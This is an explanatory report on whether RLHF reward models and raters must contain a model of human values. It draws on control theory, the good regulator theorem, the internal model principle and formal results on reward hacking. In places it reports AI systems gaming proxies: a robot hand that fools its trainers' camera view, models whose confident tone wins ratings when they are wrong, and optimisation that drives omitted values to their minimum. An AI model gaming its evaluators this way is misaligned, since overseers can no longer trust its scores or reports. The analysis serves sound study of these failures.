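# Do reward models and human overseers have to contain a model of human values?

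## How does feedback training work as a control loop, and what would its internal model be?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on goals that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to behave in ways that the second model scores highly. The method took its modern form in 2017, in work on video games and simulated robots, and companies now use many variants of it on the language models behind chat assistants. In some variants, an AI judge or an ordinary computer program scores the behaviour. In this report, "evaluator" means the person, learned model or program that does the scoring.

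Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats, autopilots and cruise control. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out in 1948, applies the same ideas to animals and organisations. People often read theorems from both fields as showing that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If that reading is right, and if RLHF is a kind of control, then some part of the training setup seems to need a model of human values. That would be awkward, because developers turned to feedback to avoid having to write those values down.

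### The parts of a control loop

The first example in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, is a house with a gas furnace and a thermostat. The house is the system, and the room temperature is its output. Someone sets a dial to 65°F, which is the target (engineers also write "setpoint"). A thermometer is the sensor. The comparator measures how far the output is from the target, here by subtracting one temperature from the other. The thermostat opens the gas valve when the room falls a little below 65°F and shuts it when the room rises a little above. Heat leaking out through the walls is the disturbance, which keeps pushing the output away from the target. The thermostat is a regulator, which is any mechanism that acts to keep some quantity within wanted bounds.

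The Pearson chapter illustrates the benefit of feedback with a car. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5 mph. An open-loop controller, which never consults the speedometer, sets the throttle to the wanted speed divided by 10. It holds 65 mph on flat road but slows to 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle to 10 times the gap between wanted and actual speed. It loses only about 0.05 mph on the same hill, though it runs about 0.6 mph too slow even on flat road.

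The open-loop design works only because the engineer built a fact about the car into the controller, the divisor 10. If the car's response changes, the speed goes wrong in proportion. The divisor is a very small internal model, meaning a part of a regulator that mirrors what the regulator must respond to. Neither controller contains any information about hills, but the closed-loop one handles them by responding to their effect on the speed. A commenter on *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, similarly pointed out that an ordinary thermostat uses the room temperature and the dial setting and never measures the weather.

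A control loop holds its sensor's reading steady, and that reading may not be what anyone cares about. If a thermostat is next to a lit fireplace, its thermometer can read 68°F while a person in the study freezes. The textbook also repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who had orders to keep a temperature reading below 300°, and whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

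### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues built the pipeline that later work follows. A person watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a general language model to produce the InstructGPT systems, and their training procedure became standard.

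Feedback training starts from a language model that has already learned to continue text and to imitate a set of human-written answers. This model is the policy, the AI system in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. Developers sample several answers from it to one prompt, and a group of people called the rater pool ranks them. InstructGPT's rater pool was about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each pair of answers yields one label recording which ranked higher, so four answers yield six labels and nine yield 36.

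*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives a real pair of answers to the question of who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking. The rater preferred the second answer.

The labels then go to the reward model, a model that learns from such judgements to score outputs. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that gives out a single number, the score r. Nobody supplies correct scores for it to copy. It learns them from the comparisons, by way of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

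P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4 (the scores are invented). The gap is 0.8 and e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 1/1.45, or about 0.69. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.37 if the rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer and 1.17 if the rater prefers the Zuma answer. An optimiser adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the average loss over all the labelled pairs.

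The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies, as Liu and colleagues point out. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. They also added a crude model of the rater's fallibility by hand, assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten, which would lower the 0.69 to 0.67.

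In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm samples answers from the policy, gets their scores from the reward model, and shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. The score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the value target, the standard that outcomes ought to meet and that the feedback is supposed to convey. An algorithm that pushes on the proxy alone can end up making the answers worse (overoptimisation), so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure the drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

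KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

P is the policy in training, Q is the starting model, and the sum runs over every answer x that the policy might give. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and becomes large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would hardly ever give. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

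The algorithm thus maximises the expected score minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ is a number that the developers pick. Lambert derives the best policy under that objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/τ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model splits evenly between the two answers about South Africa, the score gap of 0.8 gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.69 when τ = 1 and above 0.999 when τ = 0.1. With a small τ, the policy can therefore give one answer almost every time because of a score gap that might be a mistake by the reward model.

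### Laying one loop over the other

Feedback training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them and the algorithm adjusts the policy, repeatedly and with no person present. In the outer loop, raters compare fresh answers from the current policy and developers refit the reward model to the new labels. Christiano and colleagues ran both loops at once. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and without the outer loop it got no new labels from which to learn the rest. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the labelling and policy stages indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from policies that had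 not yet been through reinforcement learning. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes the policy and reward model as coupled tightly enough, when developers do keep alternating, to analyse as players in a game.

Set beside the thermostat, the parts line up roughly as follows.

| Part | House heating | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| System | The house | The policy |
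| Output | Room temperature | Answers to prompts |
| Target | The dial setting | The value target |
| Sensor | A thermometer in one room | Raters, or a reward model, reading sampled answers |
| Comparator | Dial setting minus reading | The reward model's score |
| Corrective action | Furnace on or off | A change to the policy's parameters |
| Disturbance | Heat leaking outdoors | Unfamiliar prompts, chance in sampling |

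The rows for the target and the comparator fit worst. A thermostat keeps its dial setting separate from its thermometer reading, and anyone can see the setting. A reward model mixes whatever it has picked up about the value target with its reading of the answer, and outputs only a score. No score counts as high enough, whereas a room can reach the set temperature. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the problem to RLHF taking optimisation methods from control theory, where a cost function usually has a definite best solution, and applying them to preferences, which have none.

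Papers also differ on which part of the loop is the regulator. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, treat the language model as the system, human feedback as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which proposes a cybernetics of AI agents, treats the reward model as the regulator and its accuracy and coverage as the binding limit on how well alignment can go. Under that second mapping, any internal model the loop needs is in the reward model's parameters.

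The rater could just as reasonably be called the regulator. The reward model would then be a tool that saves labour by applying a few thousand human judgements to millions of machine steps, and the internal model would be in the rater's head, with some of it in the labelling instructions. The regulator could also be the whole training process, including the developers who hire the raters, write the instructions, choose τ and decide when to stop. In that case the internal model might be scattered across people, documents and parameters, with no single component holding all of it. The engineering vocabulary permits any of these readings, so the claim that "the regulator must contain a model" applies to something different under each.

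### A model of what?

It is also unclear what the model would represent. An evaluator of AI outputs might have to model the value target, the consequences of an output, or the AI system that produced it. Ouyang and colleagues encountered all three possibilities when deciding how to test InstructGPT.

Their raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and so had to guess what those people wanted. The researchers warn that these guesses could differ from what the users actually intended, which would be a gap in the rater's model of the value target. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that raters may hold harmful opinions or be unrepresentative of the population, in which case their labels convey the wrong standard.

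Raters can know what they value and still be unable to judge an output's consequences. The InstructGPT team at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Toxic writing, for example, does damage in a chatbot but can be useful for training a toxicity filter. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand whose trainers judged it from flat images. It learned to place itself between them and the object instead of moving towards the object, because the two looked alike on the screen. The trainers knew they wanted the hand to grasp the object, but could not see that it hadn't.

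The internal model would also have to cover the system itself. Whether an answer is honest depends on how it compares with what the system in some sense believes, which Ouyang and colleagues could not check. They measured whether statements were true instead, which they admit captures only a small part of honesty. Language models trained on human approval can also sound confident when they are wrong, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the confident tone draws better ratings. However good its values were, an evaluator could discount that tone only if it modelled how the system came by its answers, not just the value target.

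### The argument in premises

According to the thesis that human values are complex, people care about many things, which trade off differently from case to case, and no short rule captures them. If so, an accurate description of the value target would have to be long, and a short one would leave out things people would miss.

With that thesis in hand, the argument runs:

1. Good regulation needs a model. Whatever regulates a system well must contain a model of what it regulates.
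2. Feedback training is regulation toward human values.
3. So the evaluator in feedback training must contain a model of human values.
4. Human values are complex, so the complexity that developers hoped to avoid writing down returns inside the evaluator.

The premise about regulation comes from the good regulator theorem, which dates from 1970 and is the work of the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Critics have found its definitions and proof loose, according to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025). *The CASE Framework* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents inside companies, still invokes the theorem when discussing the limits of human oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) also applies it to people who supervise AI, provided they sense, decide and can affect what happens next. A reward model in training appears to meet these conditions, since its scores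 change the policy's later answers, but an auditor who reads the logs afterwards does not.

People often describe feedback training as aiming at human values. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as still the basis for getting human values into AI, despite its weaknesses and later supplements, and Christiano and colleagues ended their paper with the hope that powerful systems would serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". People who build and study these systems sometimes claim less. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense. Lambert and colleagues chose the name "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation without implying an accurate picture of what people value.

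In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what a reward model combines into a single score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the labelling screen. By his account, the evaluator is already complex and reflects other things as well as values.

The step from regulation to values depends on the meaning of "what it regulates". In the heating example, the regulated system is a house and the target is a number on a dial, so a model of the house differs from a copy of the number. In feedback training, the regulated system is the policy. The conclusion about human values follows only if good regulation requires a model of the standard the regulator applies, rather than just a model of the policy or the effects of its answers.

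## What do the theorems about regulators prove?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) asked whether the designer of a regulator has to model the system first or has other options. They concluded that a model is necessary, and that a brain, since it regulates an animal's survival, must learn by forming models of its surroundings. The theorem they proved is much narrower than either conclusion, and nothing in it corresponds to a goal.

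### The theorem of 1970

The setup has a system, whose state S varies at random with fixed probabilities, and a regulator, which takes an action R. The state and the action together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S), where ψ is some rule. A regulator is just a list of the probabilities p(R|S) of each action in each state.

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

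Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 bits when the outcome is always the same and 1 bit when there are two equally likely outcomes. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower outcome entropy, H(Z).

In an invented example, a room's regulator has four possible actions, and the weather outside is cold, mild or hot, each a third of the time.

| Weather | High heat | Low heat | Everything off | Fan |
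|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Too hot | Comfortable | Too cold | Too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | Too hot | Comfortable | Comfortable |
| Hot | Too hot | Too hot | Too hot | Comfortable |

Suppose the regulator runs the fan in hot weather, leaves everything off in mild weather, and tosses a coin in cold weather to choose between low heat and off. The room is comfortable five times in six and too cold one time in six. The entropy is −(5/6)·log₂(5/6) − (1/6)·log₂(1/6), or about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks low heat in cold weather instead, the room is comfortable every time and the entropy falls to 0.

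The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome B, where A is at least as likely as B over all states together. Shifting some probability in that state from the action that leads to B to the action that leads to A would make the overall distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which always lowers its entropy. So the regulator was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. In any given state, therefore, every action an optimal regulator ever takes must lead to the same outcome.

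An optimal regulator can still act randomly when its choice doesn't affect the outcome. In mild weather, "off" and "fan" both leave the room comfortable, so a regulator could toss a coin between them and the outcome would still have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as needlessly complex. If it instead takes one action per state, R is a deterministic function of S, which they write as a mapping h from S to R. The theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator is such a function. They call the mapping a model because the regulator's actions are then the system's states "as seen through a mapping h".

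"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" concedes that an optimal regulator with unnecessary randomness need not be a model, so the "every" in its title is too strong. The paper also acknowledges that "model" and "isomorphism" have so many possible definitions that someone could make almost any similar claim true by choosing the right one.

### What the theorem leaves out

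The table allows another regulator, which turns on high heat whatever the weather, so the room is always too hot. The entropy is 0, no action is random, and R is a function of S, though a constant one. This regulator therefore passes every test in the theorem and counts as a good regulator, even though it contains no information about the weather and produces a result that nobody wants.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy. Since that policy could be constant, they do not count it as meaningful evidence of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the theorem's original paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" of any in mathematics. Wentworth's counterexample is a regulator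 that copies its input to its output, which would count as a model of the system however complicated the system was.

Wentworth also objects that the regulator in the proof has perfect access to S. The paper's diagrams show a regulator that gets its information indirectly, but in the mathematics its action can depend on the exact state. Few real regulators have such access. A rater reading an answer, for example, cannot see what a user will later do with it.

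The missing goal matters more for feedback training than either of these. Conant and Ashby's paper starts with a goal, defined as a set G of "good" events within the set of all possible outcomes. In its example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, G contains the shots that hit. The paper then switches to entropy, partly because entropy also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Without G, a hunter who misses every time scores as well as one who never misses.

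Ashby had been firmer on this point in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which says that before any regulation can begin "we must know what is important and what is wanted" (quoted in Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026). He therefore treated the goal as an input to the theory of regulation. Neither this requirement nor the 1970 proof gives any reason to think that a regulator could derive the goal from its success at regulating.

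### Repairs

The assumption that the regulator observes all of S is the easiest to remove. Suppose the regulator receives an observation X that may reveal only part of S, and maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes on a scale fixed in advance. Wentworth shows that the simplest optimal regulator then depends on X only through the posterior distribution P(S|X), the probabilities of the various system states given the observation. If two observations give the same posterior, the regulator responds to both in the same way. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from 2025, proves the corresponding result for entropy. It covers, for example, a regulator that receives only the first five bits of a ten-bit state.

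These results concern behaviour. They show that the regulator acts like one that works out P(S|X) and then discards the raw observation, but a lookup table with the right entries would act the same way. A commenter on the 2025 post also repeated the older complaint that minimising entropy doesn't specify which outcome the regulator should aim for. Replacing entropy with utility does specify this, but only because someone has supplied the utilities.

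Wentworth's main repair goes further and forces a model to exist inside the regulator. Information now comes in two stages. The regulator first receives X and stores something about it in a memory M. It then loses access to X, receives a second input Y, and must act on M and Y alone. Wentworth gives four conditions under which M has to be a model of S:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
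2. Information arrives in more than one stage, so the regulator must keep some of it until the time to act.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps the least information that still permits optimal decisions.
4. The later input can set many different tasks. Whenever two first-stage observations imply different probabilities for S, at least one possible Y calls for different actions.

A doctor's handover note has this form. At the end of a shift, the doctor has seen the test results (X) and writes a short note (M). A colleague will then have to answer a question (Y) about the patient that nobody can predict, using only the note. If any difference in the probabilities of the possible diagnoses (S) might matter to some question, the note has to preserve all of those differences. If space is tight, it should leave out everything else, such as the order in which the results came back. The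 shortest adequate note therefore contains exactly the probabilities of the diagnoses given the test results, in some encoding. Wentworth proves that M must match P(S|X) in this sense.

Feedback training has a similar structure. Raters first compare answers, the reward model's parameters retain some information from those comparisons, and the reward model must later score answers to prompts that did not exist when the raters made them. If S is the standard the raters applied, an ideal reward model would have to store exactly the information about S that the labels contain. This is the closest any version of the theorem comes to the premise the argument about human values needs.

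The theorem still falls short of proving that reward models must contain a model of human values. Real reward models are not optimal, and nothing in their training minimizes the information they store. The fourth condition can also fail. If two possible standards differ only about assisted dying and no prompt ever raises it, the reward model can discard the difference without performing any worse. The theorem also doesn't specify what S is. A reward model that has to predict raters' choices does best by storing whatever produced those choices, which could include a liking for long answers as well as the raters' values.

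Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have many examples of machines that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) wrote *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* to cover those machines too. They define a good set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. An agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

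A crude thermostat shows how a regulator can have a model under this definition. Suppose the room warms by 1°F each minute the furnace is on and cools by 1°F each minute it is off. At the end of each minute, the thermostat turns the furnace on if the room is below 65°F and off otherwise. If the room starts between 64°F and 65°F with the furnace on, a minute later it is between 65°F and 66°F with the furnace off, and it alternates between these two states forever. An observer can interpret "furnace on" as a belief that the room is between 64°F and 65°F, and "furnace off" as a belief that it is between 65°F and 66°F. These ascribed beliefs change with the thermometer readings as a reasonable person's would. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator in this way.

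Because the theorem covers every regulator, some of the models it yields are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can ascribe to it only one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable. The theorem applies equally to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, whose ascribed beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had taken their own theorem to mean that engineers should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues conclude that theirs gives engineers no reason to do so.

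In the theorem, the observer also imposes the good set. Two people could attribute different goals to the same machine without either being wrong about its mechanism. The theorem would let an observer describe any successful reward model as having a model, but it doesn't predict what researchers would find inside one.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* replaces certainty with a bound on probability. It treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs and measures each by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The measure of regulation is how much simpler the world's output becomes when someone switches the regulator on:

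Δ = K(output with regulator off) − K(output with regulator on)

The "model" is the information that the two programs share, M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R). If describing both together takes fewer bits than describing each alone, the regulator contains some of the world's structure. The theorem then bounds how probable any particular pair of programs is, given the output x that someone has observed:

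P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

C is a constant that depends on the programming language. If the regulator simplifies the output by 20 bits, a regulator and world that share only 5 bits get a probability of at most C × 2^(−15), or C divided by about 33,000. Strong regulation by a regulator that has nothing in common with its world is therefore improbable, though possible. Nobody can compute K exactly, so in practice a researcher would substitute the file size from a compression program such as gzip. The old objection applies here too, because a temperature record stuck at 350°F compresses just as well as one stuck at 65°F.

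Richens and colleagues gave up on repairing the original and proved something stronger about a different kind of agent. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, and acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. It must handle any goal with up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Under those conditions, an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities (the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to some other state) from the agent's choices alone. It does so by offering the agent either-or goals and noting which branch the agent pursues. The error is at most

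√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle 11-step goals lets us estimate P to within about 0.24, and one that can handle 101-step goals lets us estimate it to within about 0.07. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the algorithm recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the environment or act partly at random.

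Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one yields a model in the ordinary sense, since anyone who has the transition probabilities can simulate the environment. But the model covers only what happens after each action. The agent is given its goals one at a time and doesn't have to represent which of them are worth pursuing. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem might well apply to a trained policy that carries out long tasks. But a reward model that reads a finished answer and outputs one number isn't an agent of this kind, so the theorem doesn't show that it contains a world model.

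### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result with a similar name. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) studies regulators that stay exactly on target even when the system's parameters change slightly. It proves that such a regulator needs feedback from the variable it regulates and, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics of the outside signals it has to follow or cancel.

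Suppose a controller is meant to hold an output y at 20, where y is the sum of a control action u and a disturbance of 5. A proportional controller sets u by multiplying the error (the target minus the output) by a fixed gain. With a gain of 4, u = 4 × (20 − y), so y = 4 × (20 − y) + 5. This gives y = 17, which leaves an error of 3. The error can't vanish, because with no error u would be 0 and y would be 5. A gain of 99 shrinks the error to 0.15, but no finite gain removes it. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes this as the limit of error feedback alone, which needs high gain to be accurate.

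An integrator removes the error. At each step, it adds a fraction of the current error, here half, to the previous value of u. When u starts at 0, the output y is 5 and the error is 15. The error then halves at each step, to 7.5, 3.75 and 1.875, while u climbs towards 15 and y towards 20. Once the error reaches zero, u stays at 15. If the disturbance later jumps to 8, the integrator brings u down to 12 using only the error.

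If the target rises by 1 at every step, the integrator falls behind until the error is 2. It then adds half of that error, or 1, per step, so it stays 2 units behind. To close the gap, the controller needs a second integrator that stores the rate of change, so that u keeps rising by 1 per step when the error is zero. If the signal oscillates, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

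*Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2002) states the general rule that a system that adapts to a class of signals must contain a part that can generate every signal in the class. A version of Wonham's proof that uses only sets and functions shows why. He defines error feedback so that a controller receives outside input only when the system is off target. While regulation is perfect, the controller therefore runs without outside input, but its action must still match signals that may be changing. It can do that only if its own dynamics reproduce the dynamics of those signals.

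This is a real model, and it can be very small. Sontag finds one in published equations for how the bacterium *E. coli* adjusts to a constant level of a chemical in its surroundings. In those equations, the total quantity of a certain receptor acts as an integrator. *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes that an ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator, so the temperature fluctuates around the setting instead of staying exactly at it.

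Sontag calls the principle a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own assumptions. Those assumptions have to exclude trivial cases. A system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly without containing a model of anything, so Sontag requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the input, which also rules out the doorstop.

In the example, the settled controller stores the number 15, which is the difference between the target of 20 and the disturbance of 5. A target of 22 with a disturbance of 7 would also leave it at 15. The loop models how the outside signals behave over time, which here means that they stay constant. The target enters the loop only through the subtraction that measures the error. In Sontag's treatment, the choice of target is "merely a matter of convention", since a change of variables can always move it to zero. Wonham also begins with a target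 set that someone has already specified.

The principle describes what a controller needs once it receives an accurate measure of how far the output is from the target. In RLHF, the rater and the reward model must produce that measure, so applying the principle to feedback training assumes the very thing in dispute and does not explain how an evaluator comes to measure the error correctly. The principle might be relevant if the value target drifts, because a loop that models only constant standards would trail behind a steadily moving one.

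### Telling situations apart

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from his 1956 textbook, applies to measuring and judging. Variety is the number of distinct states something can be in, and under the law, the number of distinct responses a regulator has limits how much disturbance it can absorb. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and 3 responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most 3 of the disturbances, one for each response, so the 12 disturbances must produce at least 4 different outcomes whatever the regulator does. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3.58, the regulator can cancel at most 1.58, and at least 2 remain. This limit depends on the condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response, which fails in the table of room temperatures,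 where high heat alone turns three kinds of weather into one result.

Ashby drew the corollary that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Kumar and colleagues apply this to AI judges that score each answer from 1 to 5 and so can convey at most log₂ 5 (about 2.32) bits per answer. A rater who picks the better of two answers conveys at most 1 bit. A rater who ranks nine answers, as some of InstructGPT's raters did, conveys at most about 18.5 bits, even though the ranking yields 36 pairwise labels.

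The law counts distinctions without regard to which ones they are. A judge that could give a thousand different grades for spelling would have plenty of variety, and it would still pass a well-spelled lie. Kumar and colleagues, who tested AI judges with and without the material that an answer was supposed to respect, propose a condition that specifies the distinctions a judge needs. They write w for the situation behind an output, including the instructions and any source documents, y for the output, and a(y, w) for whether y is acceptable in w. A judge works from some simplified version of the situation, h(w). The simplification counts as adequate if it obeys this rule:

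whenever h(w) = h(w′), the verdicts a(y, w) and a(y, w′) agree for all outputs y

The judge may treat two situations as the same only if every possible output deserves the same verdict in both. Dividing situations into classes by this rule gives an adequate partition.

Their example is a user who asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieves some passages and replies that the cost can't be determined from them. That reply is right if the passages don't mention cost, and wrong if they give a price range per square foot. A judge that puts these two situations in one class must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. More intelligence at a later stage does not help, because processing can't restore a distinction that the judge's input has lost. But two sets of passages that give the same price range in different words can share a class.

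Kumar and colleagues take the letter h from Conant and Ashby, whose theorem is about actions that minimise entropy. The extension to verdicts is their own, and it doesn't depend on the older theorem because the example already contains the proof. If a judge treats two situations as the same when they call for different verdicts on some output, it will misjudge that output in one of them.

This condition is the best available replacement for the premise that good regulation needs a model, and human values enter it through a(y, w). A judge can merge the two situations about the house if the standard covers only grammar, but not if it also covers honesty. Each further thing that people care about can require more divisions. If twenty separate yes-or-no facts about a situation matter, and for each fact there is some output whose acceptability depends on that fact alone, then an adequate partition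 needs 2²⁰ classes, or more than a million. Such a partition can still be described briefly by listing the twenty questions, so the number of classes is a poor guide to the length of the description.

Even a perfect partition does not determine the verdicts. Two judges who always give opposite verdicts need exactly the same partition, since any two situations that differ for one also differ for the other.

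## How accurate must a reward model be?

Real reward models always score some answers wrongly because they learn from a limited number of comparisons. The damage depends on which answers they score wrongly and on how strongly the training algorithm pushes the policy towards high scores.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Suppose someone has 10 units to spend on two things, and that spending x₁ on one and x₂ on the other has a true value of √x₁ + √x₂. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less value than the one before it. The reward model has learned about only one of the two things, so the proxy reward is √x₁. At the start, each thing gets 4 units and 2 units are unspent. An algorithm that raises the proxy might take these steps:

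| Spending (x₁, x₂) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| (6, 4) | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| (8, 2) | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy and the true value both rise at first, because the algorithm uses the two idle units. After that, every unit added to x₁ comes out of x₂, so the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. The best possible division, (5, 5), has a true value of 4.47. The algorithm comes within about 0.02 of that, but it keeps moving units to x₁ and leaves the person with less true value than at the start.

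The example simplifies a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to study incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, however much the person cares about it. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the algorithm could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

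The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy included only two of these four attributes, and for every choice of two, continued optimisation eventually reduced the total value below its starting level.

How much harm an omission does depends on what the person values. If the true value above were x₁ + x₂, (10, 0) would be as good as (5, 5), and a proxy that ignored x₂ would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing the world too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, as with the square roots, tend to make the second condition hold.

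### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise by any method and to any degree. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, A and B, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises J for the proxy while lowering J for the true reward.

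Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It sometimes gives equal scores to policies of different value, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one. Rounding the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each of them 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen.

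The safe cases depend on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable, because it reverses the true order of two policies. Cleaning the attic for certain has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom nine times in ten has a lower proxy score, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9.

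The general proof uses the fact that average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. We can picture policies as points on a map, and the proxy and true rewards as two planes above it. Unless the planes slope in exactly the same direction or one of them is flat, some step on the map goes uphill on the proxy and downhill on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score (the trivial case).

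A hackable proxy stays hackable even if we consider only policies that already score well on it, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Each set still contains a region of the space of possible policies, and the proof works for any such region. The policies within a small KL divergence of the starting model also fill a region around it, so the KL penalty used in RLHF can limit the damage from a hackable proxy but can't make the proxy unhackable.

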